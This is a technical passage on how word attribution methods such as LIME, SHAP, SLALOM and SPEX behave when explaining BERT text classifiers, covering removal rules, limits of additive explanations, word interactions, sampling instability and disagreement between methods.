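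Filling gaps this way can also restore the original word, which LIME still records as missing. This pulls the word's score towards zero. When a film-review sentence lacks a single word, BERT's first guess is the original word about 49% of the time. The rate is probably lower in LIME's copies, which have more gaps.

#### A replacement has its own effect

Replacing a word instead of deleting it can also distort its score, because the replacement has a meaning of its own. "The scrolling is slow!" had log odds of 3.0 for a complaint, and deleting "slow" gave the word a score of 2.6. Suppose the log odds are −3.0 with "great" in place of "slow" and 2.8 with "bad". The score is then 6.0 relative to "great" and 0.2 relative to "bad". Both replacements produce good English, but neither score measures the effect of having no adjective. Averaging over many replacements, as Kim and colleagues do, makes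 the result depend less on any one of them, but it still depends on the probabilities the language model assigns to them. Using fluent text therefore reduces BERT's reaction to damaged sentences but makes it harder to define what a word's absence means.

### Altered texts from large language models

Large language models can rewrite much more of a sentence than BERT can. In *LLiMe* (2025), Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues use a large language model to write whole new sentences near the original. These sentences use words the original lacks and together cover all the classes. Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so a linear surrogate can't be used to identify which change affected the output.

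LIME-LLM first chooses which words to remove. A language model must then fill the gaps without changing any other word. It writes 20 texts per explanation, ten intended to keep the predicted label and ten intended to change it.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base with 50 sentences from SST-2, 50 hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. They used only sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and compared the scores with the words people had marked as reasons for the label. They measured agreement with ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for random scores. They also evaluated Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

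| | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

#### The gain over LIME

LIME-LLM has the highest value in every column, and Mihaila and colleagues report gains of 34% to 135% over LIME. The largest gain is on CoLA, where LIME's 0.255 is far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both. Mihaila and colleagues say LIME got this result on CoLA because broken sentences provide no signal, but scores with no signal would be close to 0.5.

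A mix-up over which class LIME explained would fit the numbers better. Suppose LIME always explained "acceptable" on CoLA, "normal" on HateXplain and "positive" on SST-2. All the CoLA test sentences were unacceptable and none of the HateXplain posts were normal, so LIME's scores would mostly point the wrong way on both. SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so the errors would roughly cancel out and leave a value near 0.5. This is only an inference from the results, but until someone checks it, the percentages are poor evidence about fluent text.

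It is also uncertain whether Mihaila and colleagues used the kernel width of 0.75 that they report, which is not the default for text. If they did, then in a text of twenty distinct words, a copy missing one word would have a weight of about 0.003, and a copy missing two would have almost none. LIME would then roughly rank words by the effect of deleting each one alone, and its scores would be much smaller. This could change LIME's accuracy but would hardly reverse the ranking.

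Partition SHAP is a more useful baseline because its values are all slightly above chance. LIME-LLM beats it by 0.05 to 0.15. On SST-2, however, Partition SHAP does better on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (0.455 against 0.425), which gives more weight to whether the highest-scoring words are the marked ones.

#### Whose judgement do the scores reflect?

All of these numbers measure plausibility. LIME-LLM has an advantage on this measure because the language model is given the predicted label and the method removes strong sentiment words first. Both steps introduce a judgement about which words should matter, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

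The scores also depend on which language model writes the texts. LIME-LLM reached 0.681 on SST-2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.665, but only 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The BERT classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the replacements. The small number of texts probably adds to this dependence, because a surrogate for a twenty-word sentence has 21 unknowns, counting the constant, and 20 texts can't determine them without extra assumptions.

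Writing the texts for 150 explanations took almost an hour. LLiMe took 11 hours and failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its value for that dataset is weak evidence about the method.

### Training BERT on masked text

The other way to meet the validity condition is to train the classifier on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues add a second version of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all differences between removal rules.

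Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a similar method, leaving half the texts in each training batch intact and masking words in the rest at random rates between 0% and 100%. RoBERTa's accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of 16 datasets, though training could take about twice as many passes through the data. In a statistical test of the model's internal vectors, masked texts were consistently similar to the training data only after this kind of training.

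Masked training also gives [MASK] a clearer meaning, because the classifier learns to predict the label from whatever words remain. Suppose that "The scrolling is ___!" ends in "slow" 60% of the time and "smooth" 40%, and that the probability of a complaint is 0.95 with "slow" and 0.05 with "smooth". A well-trained model should then give the masked text a probability of about 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Kim and colleagues compute this average from many sampled words, but a classifier trained on masked text needs only one call. Masked training also brings SHAP closer to the conditional value that Lundberg and Lee used to define it.

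A predictable word can still get a low score when it is removed on its own, because BERT, which was trained on masked text, can work out what the word was. SHAP handles this better because it also measures the word's effect when the words that make it predictable are missing.

Hase and colleagues' results suggest how much the damage may matter. They removed the words that LIME ranked highest and measured the fall in BERT's confidence. On five datasets, the fall was 8% to 35% smaller in models trained on reduced texts than in ordinary ones. They attribute such differences to unfamiliar input, which makes an ordinary model's confidence easier to push towards 0 or 1. Training on reduced texts may also have taught BERT to use more of the remaining words, so losing the top ones mattered less.

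Madsen, Reddy and Chandar could not settle this either. Methods that mask words gave the most faithful scores after masked training, but the researchers did not run the same comparison on ordinary models because they considered the test invalid there. They also did not include LIME or SHAP.

Masked training is practical for a team that is about to fine-tune its own BERT. It doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model, whose predictions may depend on different words. For an existing classifier, [MASK] or attention masking is the better-supported choice. Repeating the explanation with a second removal rule shows which scores depend on the rule.

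## Can a sum of word scores describe a model built on attention?

An additive explanation assumes that each word adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever other words are present. No removal rule avoids this assumption, and "not good film" violates it. The interaction between "not" and "good" is the output for both words, minus the output for each alone, plus the output for the empty text:

−2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3

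LIME and SHAP spread this −3 over the single words, and every way of doing so gets some versions of the text wrong. "Film" never changes the output, so four versions are enough to show the errors:

| Words present | Classifier | Best additive fit | Sum of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1.75 | −2.5 |
| good | +2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| not, good | −2 | −1.25 | −2 |

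With all versions weighted equally, the least-squares fit is off by 0.75 on each output and explains 74% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.74). SHAP gives the words the same scores as this fit, −2.5 and +0.5, but its constant must equal the output for the empty text. Its sums are therefore exact for the empty and full texts but off by 1.5 for the versions in between, which lowers R² to 0.49. More samples can't reduce either error, because both come from the additive form.

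### Why repeating a word matters

Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the attention-based type of model to which BERT belongs, cannot be additive except in trivial cases.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect perfect perfect". With *k* copies, every copy has the same key and the same value vector v, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k. The weighted average is then

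s = (1/k)·v + (1/k)·v + … + (1/k)·v = v

The average is the same for one copy of the word as for ten, so the rest of the layer receives the same input and returns the same output. An additive model adds the word's weight for each copy. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, the log odds are 1.5 for one copy, 3.0 for two and 4.5 for three. The transformer cannot match this with any choice of parameters.

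Adding more layers doesn't change this result. The first layer gives every copy of the word the same output vector, whatever the length of the text, so the second layer, like the first, receives copies of a single vector. The proof also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first word alone.

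#### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes a model without position vectors. BERT has them, and they would let it distinguish the first "perfect" from the second. Leemann and colleagues reply that BERT would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far more possible texts than its feed-forward networks can store.

They also treat [CLS] as an ordinary word. This simplification matters because [CLS] is always present in BERT and receives attention itself. Its share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer, which gives the model a way to count words.

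Suppose [CLS] and every word get equal attention, each word's value vector contains its additive weight and a 1, and the value vector of [CLS] contains two zeros. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, a text containing only that word gives averages of 0.75 and 0.50. Repeating it twice gives 1.00 and 0.67, and three times gives 1.125 and 0.75. Dividing the first average by one minus the second yields 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, as the additive model requires. A feed-forward network can approximate this division for texts up to a fixed length, and it needs only the two averages as input, however many texts are possible.

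BERT's architecture therefore doesn't strictly rule out additive behaviour. Whether a trained BERT behaves this way is a question for experiments.

#### Experiments on unmodified models

Leemann and colleagues generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words with known weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.0 for "bad" and 0 for "movie". The sum of the weights gave the log odds of the positive label, so the correct classifier was additive. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and the decoder GPT-2 on these texts, keeping each model's usual position vectors and special tokens.

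On texts that repeated "perfect", fully connected networks roughly followed the straight line, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed with length. Adding layers made no difference. These test texts are unusual, since only one word in twenty in the training data was "perfect". But the fully connected networks were trained on the same kind of data, so the contrast suggests that additive rules are harder for transformers to learn.

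A four-layer BERT shows the same pattern. It gave "perfect" log odds of 2.5 and "perfect perfect" also 2.5, although adding the two words' scores would give 5.0. "Worst" got −2.6, "worst worst" −2.5, and "worst perfect" 0.0. All five outputs are close to the average of the words' separate scores.

Repetition also affects SHAP. If the output is 2.5 whether "perfect" appears once or five times, and the base value is 0, SHAP gives the single word a score of 2.5 and each of the five copies 0.5. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, with scores above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. SHAP divides the model's output correctly here, but its scores are not the weights that generated the data.

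The mismatch is smaller on ordinary texts. On new random texts from the same source, a linear surrogate for the twelve-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.45. The true log odds of such texts have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs vary about as much, the surrogate's error is less than a tenth of their variance.

### SLALOM: two scores for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages instead of adding. SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, gives each token a value *v* and an importance *s*. The value is the output for the token alone, and the importance determines how much the token counts when others are present:

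F(text) = α_1·v_1 + … + α_n·v_n, where α_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

This is a single round of attention in which a token's importance doesn't depend on its context. Adding the same number to all the importances leaves the attention weights unchanged, so SLALOM fixes their sum.

If, in the text "slow scrolling", "slow" has a value of 4 and an importance of 2, and "scrolling" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The log odds of a complaint are then 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.64. Removing "scrolling" raises them to 4, even though its value is positive, because the average then includes only "slow".

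If a model follows this formula exactly, 2V − 1 calls are enough to find the scores for V distinct tokens, so 20 distinct tokens need 39 calls. In the example, three calls give 4 for "slow", 1 for "scrolling" and 3.64 for both. The weight of "slow" is then (3.64 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.88, and the difference in importance is ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

This procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues use thousands of calls to the model in practice. Their faster version, SLALOM-eff, fits the scores to BERT's outputs on random pairs of tokens from the text. These pairs are even less like normal writing than LIME's copies. The other version, SLALOM-fidel, removes up to five random tokens from the full text.

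#### How well SLALOM predicts BERT

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from each text and used the scores to predict how the output would change. Predictions from SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than those from its closest competitor, a method that traces relevance back through the layers. LIME and SHAP did no better than that competitor.

Some of this advantage may come from the sampling. SLALOM-fidel was fitted to texts with a few tokens missing, much like the test texts, whereas the altered copies LIME normally uses are missing about half their words. Fitting a linear surrogate to the same lightly altered texts would show how much the averaging formula contributes.

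SLALOM can't represent every interaction either. If "not" scores −1 and "good" scores +2, any weighted average of the two lies between those values, so SLALOM can't reproduce the output of −2 for "not good". It can handle repetition and competition between words, but not negation that reverses a word's meaning. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

Words are also harder to rank with two scores than with one. Leemann and colleagues combine the two as v·e^s, which they derive from the effect of slightly reducing a token's weight. But that effect is proportional to e^s·(v − F), where F is the output for the whole text. In the example, their formula gives "scrolling" a positive score, although the word lowers the output.

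The separate scores can still help find a model's faults. In a case study of about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews, Leemann and colleagues noticed that a BERT classifier treated words such as "anyway", "somehow" and "probably" as strongly negative. They made four small edits to a review, such as adding some of these words, and changed the prediction from positive to negative without really changing the review's content.

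### Does LIME need an additive model?

The theorem is about models that match an additive formula exactly on all texts up to a given length. LIME relies on a much weaker condition, that a sum of word scores approximates the model on altered copies of one text. A model can meet this condition even if no additive formula matches it exactly on all texts up to that length.

Additivity also depends on how words are removed. In the earlier attention example, deleting "scrolling" raised the weight on "slow" from 0.40 to 0.53. Replacing each missing word with [MASK] keeps the text the same length, and if [MASK] drew as much attention as the pieces it replaced, the weight on "slow" would stay at 0.40. A single layer with such fixed weights and a linear output is additive over the masked copies.

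Lopardo and colleagues analyse a similar case, a classifier with one attention layer. In their formula, LIME's score for a word is approximately a multiple of the word's attention weight plus a constant. The word's value vector and the final layer determine the multiple, so two words with equal attention can get scores of different sizes and opposite signs.

This result depends on how the paper's model handles short texts. It pads each text to a fixed length, and the padding receives attention. The theorem assumes that the words of the text are all distinct and fill only a small share of that length. Under these conditions, removing some words hardly affects the attention on the rest, so the model is already nearly additive. BERT normally ignores padding and has more layers, so the theorem can't establish that LIME fits BERT well.

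The factor of 1.5 in their formula also seems too large. LIME recovers the weights of an additive classifier exactly, so in this nearly additive case the factor should be 1. The proof assumes that, among the copies that keep a given word, every number of removed words is equally likely, but such copies tend to have fewer words removed. Correcting this scales all scores equally and does not change their signs or ranking.

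#### Good rankings

Leemann and colleagues' own tests show that additive scores can rank the words in BERT's input well. The insertion test adds words in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction approaches the one for the full text. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring words first and measures how much the prediction falls. The tests used a two-layer BERT for film reviews and a six-layer BERT for restaurant reviews.

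| | Insertion, film reviews (lower is better) | Deletion, film reviews (higher is better) | Deletion, restaurant reviews (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.024 | 0.875 | 0.797 |
| SHAP | 0.026 | 0.881 | 0.859 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.023 | 0.901 | 0.667 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.031 | 0.885 | 0.863 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.557 | 0.084 | 0.249 |

On the film reviews, LIME and SHAP do as well as SLALOM and much better than Integrated Gradients. On the restaurant reviews, SLALOM-fidel does worse than LIME and SHAP, although it was designed to predict changes in the output accurately. These tests use only the ranking of the words by score, so a method can do well even if its scores are far too large or too small.

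#### Weaker predictions

A direct test of the additive form is to use it to predict the model's output for randomly masked texts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) did this for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, with 20 reviews in each length group and 10,000 random copies per review. In each copy, the unknown-word token replaced about half the words. The table shows the average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average output. The third column is for a surrogate that scores every pair of words as well as every word.

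| Words in the review | LIME | SHAP | Words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | −1.17 | not run | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | −6.77 | not run | 0.76 |

In short reviews, LIME's word scores reproduce most of the variation in DistilBERT's output, and pairs of words account for most of the rest. In longer reviews, the scores fail to reproduce about a third of the variation. Some of this may come from how DistilBERT responds to texts full of unknown-word tokens, so the scores might fit better on normal sentences with one or two words changed.

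The negative values for SHAP mean that it predicts worse than always guessing the average. Its scores must add up exactly for the empty text and the full text, as in the "not good film" example, and half-masked copies are far from both. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are meant to divide up the full prediction and are not designed to predict the model's output for such copies.

Using more samples doesn't make a sum of single-word scores match the model's output. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to DistilBERT's outputs on reviews of 256 to 512 words. Its accuracy levelled off as they added model calls, while a surrogate that included interactions between words kept improving.

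### Scores for pairs of words

If single-word scores leave out interactions, one remedy is to report interactions separately. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs. It starts from the four-term difference that gave −3 for "not" and "good", which measures how far the joint effect of two inputs departs from the sum of their separate effects (*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025)). It then averages this difference over sets T of the other words:

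I_ij = Σ_(T ⊆ N∖{i,j}) [ |T|! · (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ]

In "not good film", T is either empty or contains "film", and each case has a weight of 1/2. The difference is −3 in both cases, so the index for "not" and "good" is −3. The index is 0 for any pair that includes "film".

The interaction score of −3 can't be added to the ordinary Shapley values, because the word scores of −2.5 and +0.5 already include the interaction. The total would be −5 instead of −2. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the original 1999 interaction index dropped the requirement that scores sum to the prediction, and the 2019 Shapley–Taylor index restored it. Limited to single words and pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index gives "not" −1, "good" +2 and the pair −3, which add up to −2. These scores are also easier to read, because "good" appears as praise and the pair's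 score shows that "not" reverses it.

Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which seem odd out of context. SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

The sign of an interaction doesn't show its cause. In the earlier example "slow and laggy", either adjective alone raises the log odds of a complaint to 3, and both together also give 3. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, the same as for "not good", but here it is negative because the words are redundant, not because one reverses the other. The two cases differ in their single-word terms, which are +3 for each adjective but −1 for "not" and +2 for "good".

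*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested whether a pairwise Shapley index can detect redundancy between words. The training data for a multilingual intent classifier contained invented words, including two that were each enough to decide the label. The index identified the type of evidence with an F1 score of 0.901, compared with 0.300 for a Bayesian method. The planted pattern held only for the redundant words, so the test doesn't cover words that matter only in combination.

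#### The cost of interaction scores

A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and one of 500 words has 124,750. Exact pair scores for a text of M words need the model's outputs for all 2^M versions of the text. Exact Shapley values need the same outputs, so scoring the pairs in a short text takes no extra model calls. Longer texts are harder because there are many more pair scores than word scores to estimate from a limited sample of versions.

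Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that, for one standard estimator, the bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of words for pairs of words, and to the square of that number for triples. If a text doubles in length, keeping the same bound therefore takes about twice as many model calls for pairs and about four times as many for triples.

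SPEX avoids listing all combinations by assuming that only a few matter. It chooses masking patterns with an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the combinations with large effects from the model's outputs. In Kang and colleagues' main experiments, it used 21,504 calls for texts of 12 to 36 words, over four times LIME's default. A text of up to 14 words has at most 16,384 versions, so running all of them takes fewer calls and gives exact scores.

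ProxySPEX predicts as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth as many calls to the model. It fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. Butler and colleagues found that a strong interaction among several inputs usually comes with strong effects for its smaller subsets. Decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one input at a time.

Thies and colleagues also use trees in their method, ProxySHAP, but compute the trees' interaction scores with a faster exact formula. They can correct the scores using the differences between the trees' outputs and the model's. They recommend this correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs, because it can add more noise than it removes in larger ones. Across 54 datasets that included text, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions.

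Even with faster estimation, the reader has many more numbers to interpret. Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and that a useful display depends on the type of data. A practical explanation could keep the single-word scores, add only the few strongest word pairs, and report R² with and without the pairs to show how much they improve the fit.

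## Why do scores change between runs, settings and methods?

Two people can get different word scores for the same BERT prediction because they drew different random samples, used different settings, or chose methods that define importance differently. Calling the model more times reduces only the differences that come from sampling.

### Random sampling

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the classifier on a random selection of altered texts, so their scores have a margin of error, like the results of an opinion poll. This error is easiest to calculate for a simpler method, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words. In "not good film", the effect of "good" is +2 or −1, depending on the order, so an estimate of its Shapley value (+0.5) from *m* random orders has a standard error of 1.5/√m. With 25 orders, the standard error is 0.3, and about one run in 19 gives "good" a negative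 score. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

Mardaoui and Garreau's bound on the number of copies LIME needs grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 512. The bound also contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which rises steeply as the kernel width ν shrinks and is about 10^69 at the default width of 0.25. The bound covers the worst case, and real texts need far fewer copies, but long texts and narrow kernels still make LIME less stable in practice.

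#### Kernel SHAP on BERT

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measures how much Kernel SHAP scores vary between runs on two fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers, one that sorts Yelp restaurant reviews by sentiment and one that judges how two sentences relate (MNLI). The researchers computed scores for 500 texts from each dataset with five random seeds and compared the runs in pairs. In the table, the rank correlation is 1 if two runs put all tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. "Top five" is the average number of tokens that appear in both runs' top fives.

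| Samples per text | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top five | Yelp: seconds | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top five | MNLI: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
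| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 samples, two explanations of the same Yelp review share only about one of their top five tokens. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, which is a low standard, yet reaching it takes about 2,000 samples on MNLI and more on Yelp. No sample size they tested gives a fully stable ranking. The correlation falls as texts get longer, and the drop is already clear at 20 tokens. They suggest this happens because a small sample often misses the combinations of words that affect the label.

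Rank correlation makes scores look somewhat less stable than they are. Suppose a 20-word text has two words with large scores, which both runs rank first and second, and 18 words with scores near zero, which come out in random order. The average rank correlation is then only 0.27, although the runs agree on the two words that matter. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) examines how the choice of measure affects LIME's apparent stability on text. In the table above, 25 random orders do better than 8,000 Kernel SHAP samples on Yelp by rank correlation, but not by the top five words.

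#### LIME on BERT

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They explained the same texts using between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each, and compared each result with the explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets and 71.5% on film reviews. Explanations were less stable for longer texts. On the film reviews, small changes in the number of copies changed the explanations considerably when there were fewer than about 4,000.

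Burger and colleagues did not identify the cause, but it is probably sampling error, because the limits that LIME's scores approach do not depend on the number of copies. Two runs with 5,000 copies each would probably agree better than these averages suggest, since many of the comparisons used fewer copies.

Finding one dominant word takes fewer copies than ranking all the words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that decided the label. They found that LIME located these words much better with 1,000 copies than with 100, but hardly better with 3,000 than with 1,000.

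Whether LIME or SHAP is more stable depends on the task and the number of samples. *LEMON* (2021) computed each explanation with two different random seeds and found SHAP more stable than LIME. The model was BERT-Mini, a small BERT used to predict whether two records described the same thing. The paper's stability measure slightly favours SHAP, which scores every token, over LIME, which reports only the top few.

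Random variation also limits what we can conclude from comparing explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) changed how a classifier's age input was represented and compared the resulting change in age's score with the variation between repeated runs. Kernel SHAP's change exceeded this variation in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. The data were tabular, but the same check could help show whether editing a text changes a word's score by more than the variation between runs.

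### Settings

More samples cannot reconcile two explanations that use different settings, because their scores approach different limits.

#### Kernel width

Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text against the kernel width. The score was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. So "came" appears to support a class at the default width of 0.25 and to oppose it at 0.1. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

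A narrow kernel sounds more "local", but it doesn't always give better scores. In the "not good film" example, the scores for an unlimited number of random copies are:

| Kernel | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (equal weights) | −2.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Default, 0.25 | −2.76 | +0.24 | +0.53 |
| Very narrow | −3.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

As the kernel narrows, the three copies with two words dominate the fit. "Good" ends up with no score, and the false score for "film" rises to +1.00.

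A narrow kernel also wastes samples, because most copies get almost no weight. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted copies would be as informative is

n_eff = (Σ π_i)² / Σ π_i²

For a text of 20 distinct words, LIME's 5,000 weighted copies have an effective sample size of about 3,200 at the default kernel width, 1,500 at a width of 0.1 and 740 at 0.05.

#### Library defaults

Several libraries offer a method called LIME, but their defaults describe different procedures. DIANNA's *lime_text* keeps the original's 5,000 copies and kernel width. Interpreto's *LIME*, in a library for explaining language models, departs much further from it:

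| | Original LIME | ferret | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies for a 20-token text | 5,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Output explained | Probability | Probability | Logit |
| Unit | Distinct word | Word piece | Word |
| Removal | Random number of units, then which ones | As in the original | Each unit with probability 0.5 |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | Computed by a function |

Interpreto uses only 100 copies by default, so its explanations probably vary a lot between runs. Burger and colleagues say that an earlier study greatly overstated LIME's instability by using only 500. The example in Interpreto's documentation uses 20, which is too few to determine the scores of a 20-word text without extra assumptions.

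Removing each word with probability 0.5 also changes which texts LIME tests. In a 20-word text, the chance that at least one of 100 copies lacks two words or fewer is about 2%, whereas about a tenth of the copies from the original sampling do. This sampling produces different scores, but it isn't worse in every respect. With equal weights, it removes the false score for "film".

### Different definitions of importance

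Two methods can disagree even with identical settings and no sampling error. For example, the exact leave-one-out score and exact Shapley value of "good" in "not good film" have opposite signs.

Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the rank of the token "eastwood" depends on the scoring method, even though the BERT classifier stays the same. The token ranks highest when scored by the length of the gradient, which is never negative. Integrated Gradients ranks it in the middle, and LIME and the product of gradient and input rank it lowest.

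The same token can rank first by gradient length and last by the product of gradient and input, even though both scores show a strong effect. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the token's vector is (−1, 0.5), the gradient's length is 5, but the product of gradient and input is 3 × (−1) + (−4) × 0.5 = −5. The lowest score on a signed scale can therefore mean a strong negative effect rather than an unimportant token. A developer can't tell from the rankings alone whether the classifier relies on actors' names.

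#### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one said that raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

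The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They used an LSTM, an older type of network, trained to sort news by topic, so the numbers may differ for BERT. LIME's rankings correlated with those of other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs of methods, less than a tenth of the top 11 words matched in both word and position.

That last measure is very strict. If two methods rank words in the same order except that one puts an extra word first, their top 11 lists share ten words but none in the same position. Sampling error may also contribute to the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than earlier work recommended, but the results for BERT suggest that the usual recommendations are much too low.

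Methods can also disagree about transformers. *Order in the Court* (2021) found less agreement between methods for a transformer than for a simpler network, and Jukić and colleagues found very little on texts that a classifier had learned easily. This may be because such texts contain several words that would each be enough for the classifier's prediction, and methods divide credit among redundant words differently.

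When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the practitioners had no common way to choose between them. In 86% of responses, they described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They picked Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, which suggests it has a good reputation but doesn't show that its explanations are faithful.

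Sarpong and Commey propose a more systematic approach, which is to first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compare their removal rules or reference inputs, and then measure each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. Many published comparisons of a probability-based LIME with a logit-based SHAP would fail the first check because the two methods explain different outputs.

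#### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution scores can't reliably answer questions about how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, or local accuracy: the scores and the average output on the reference inputs add up to the model's output.
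- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that some reference inputs lie outside the range of interest. The class of models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which is usually true of neural networks.

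A score that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the output. Suppose two models each have one input, which equals 1, and the reference is 0. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output of model A rises steadily from 0 to 1. The output of model B also starts at 0, but it rises above 1 and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output, so both models get a score of 1 − 0 = 1. But a small increase in the input from 1 would raise the output of A and lower that of B.

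The proof shows that such pairs exist for any two behaviours and any score. If sensitivity and specificity are a test's worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour, any test that uses only the scores must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The theorem rules out a guarantee of beating a coin toss on every model in the class, but it doesn't mean that SHAP is right only half the time on real models. To check real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on tabular data and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

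The original theorem compares different models that get the same score. Sarpong and Commey cite it as evidence that attribution methods must disagree, but it doesn't compare methods applied to the same model. It also doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the model's output, and it doesn't directly cover word removal, because a word can only be present or absent.

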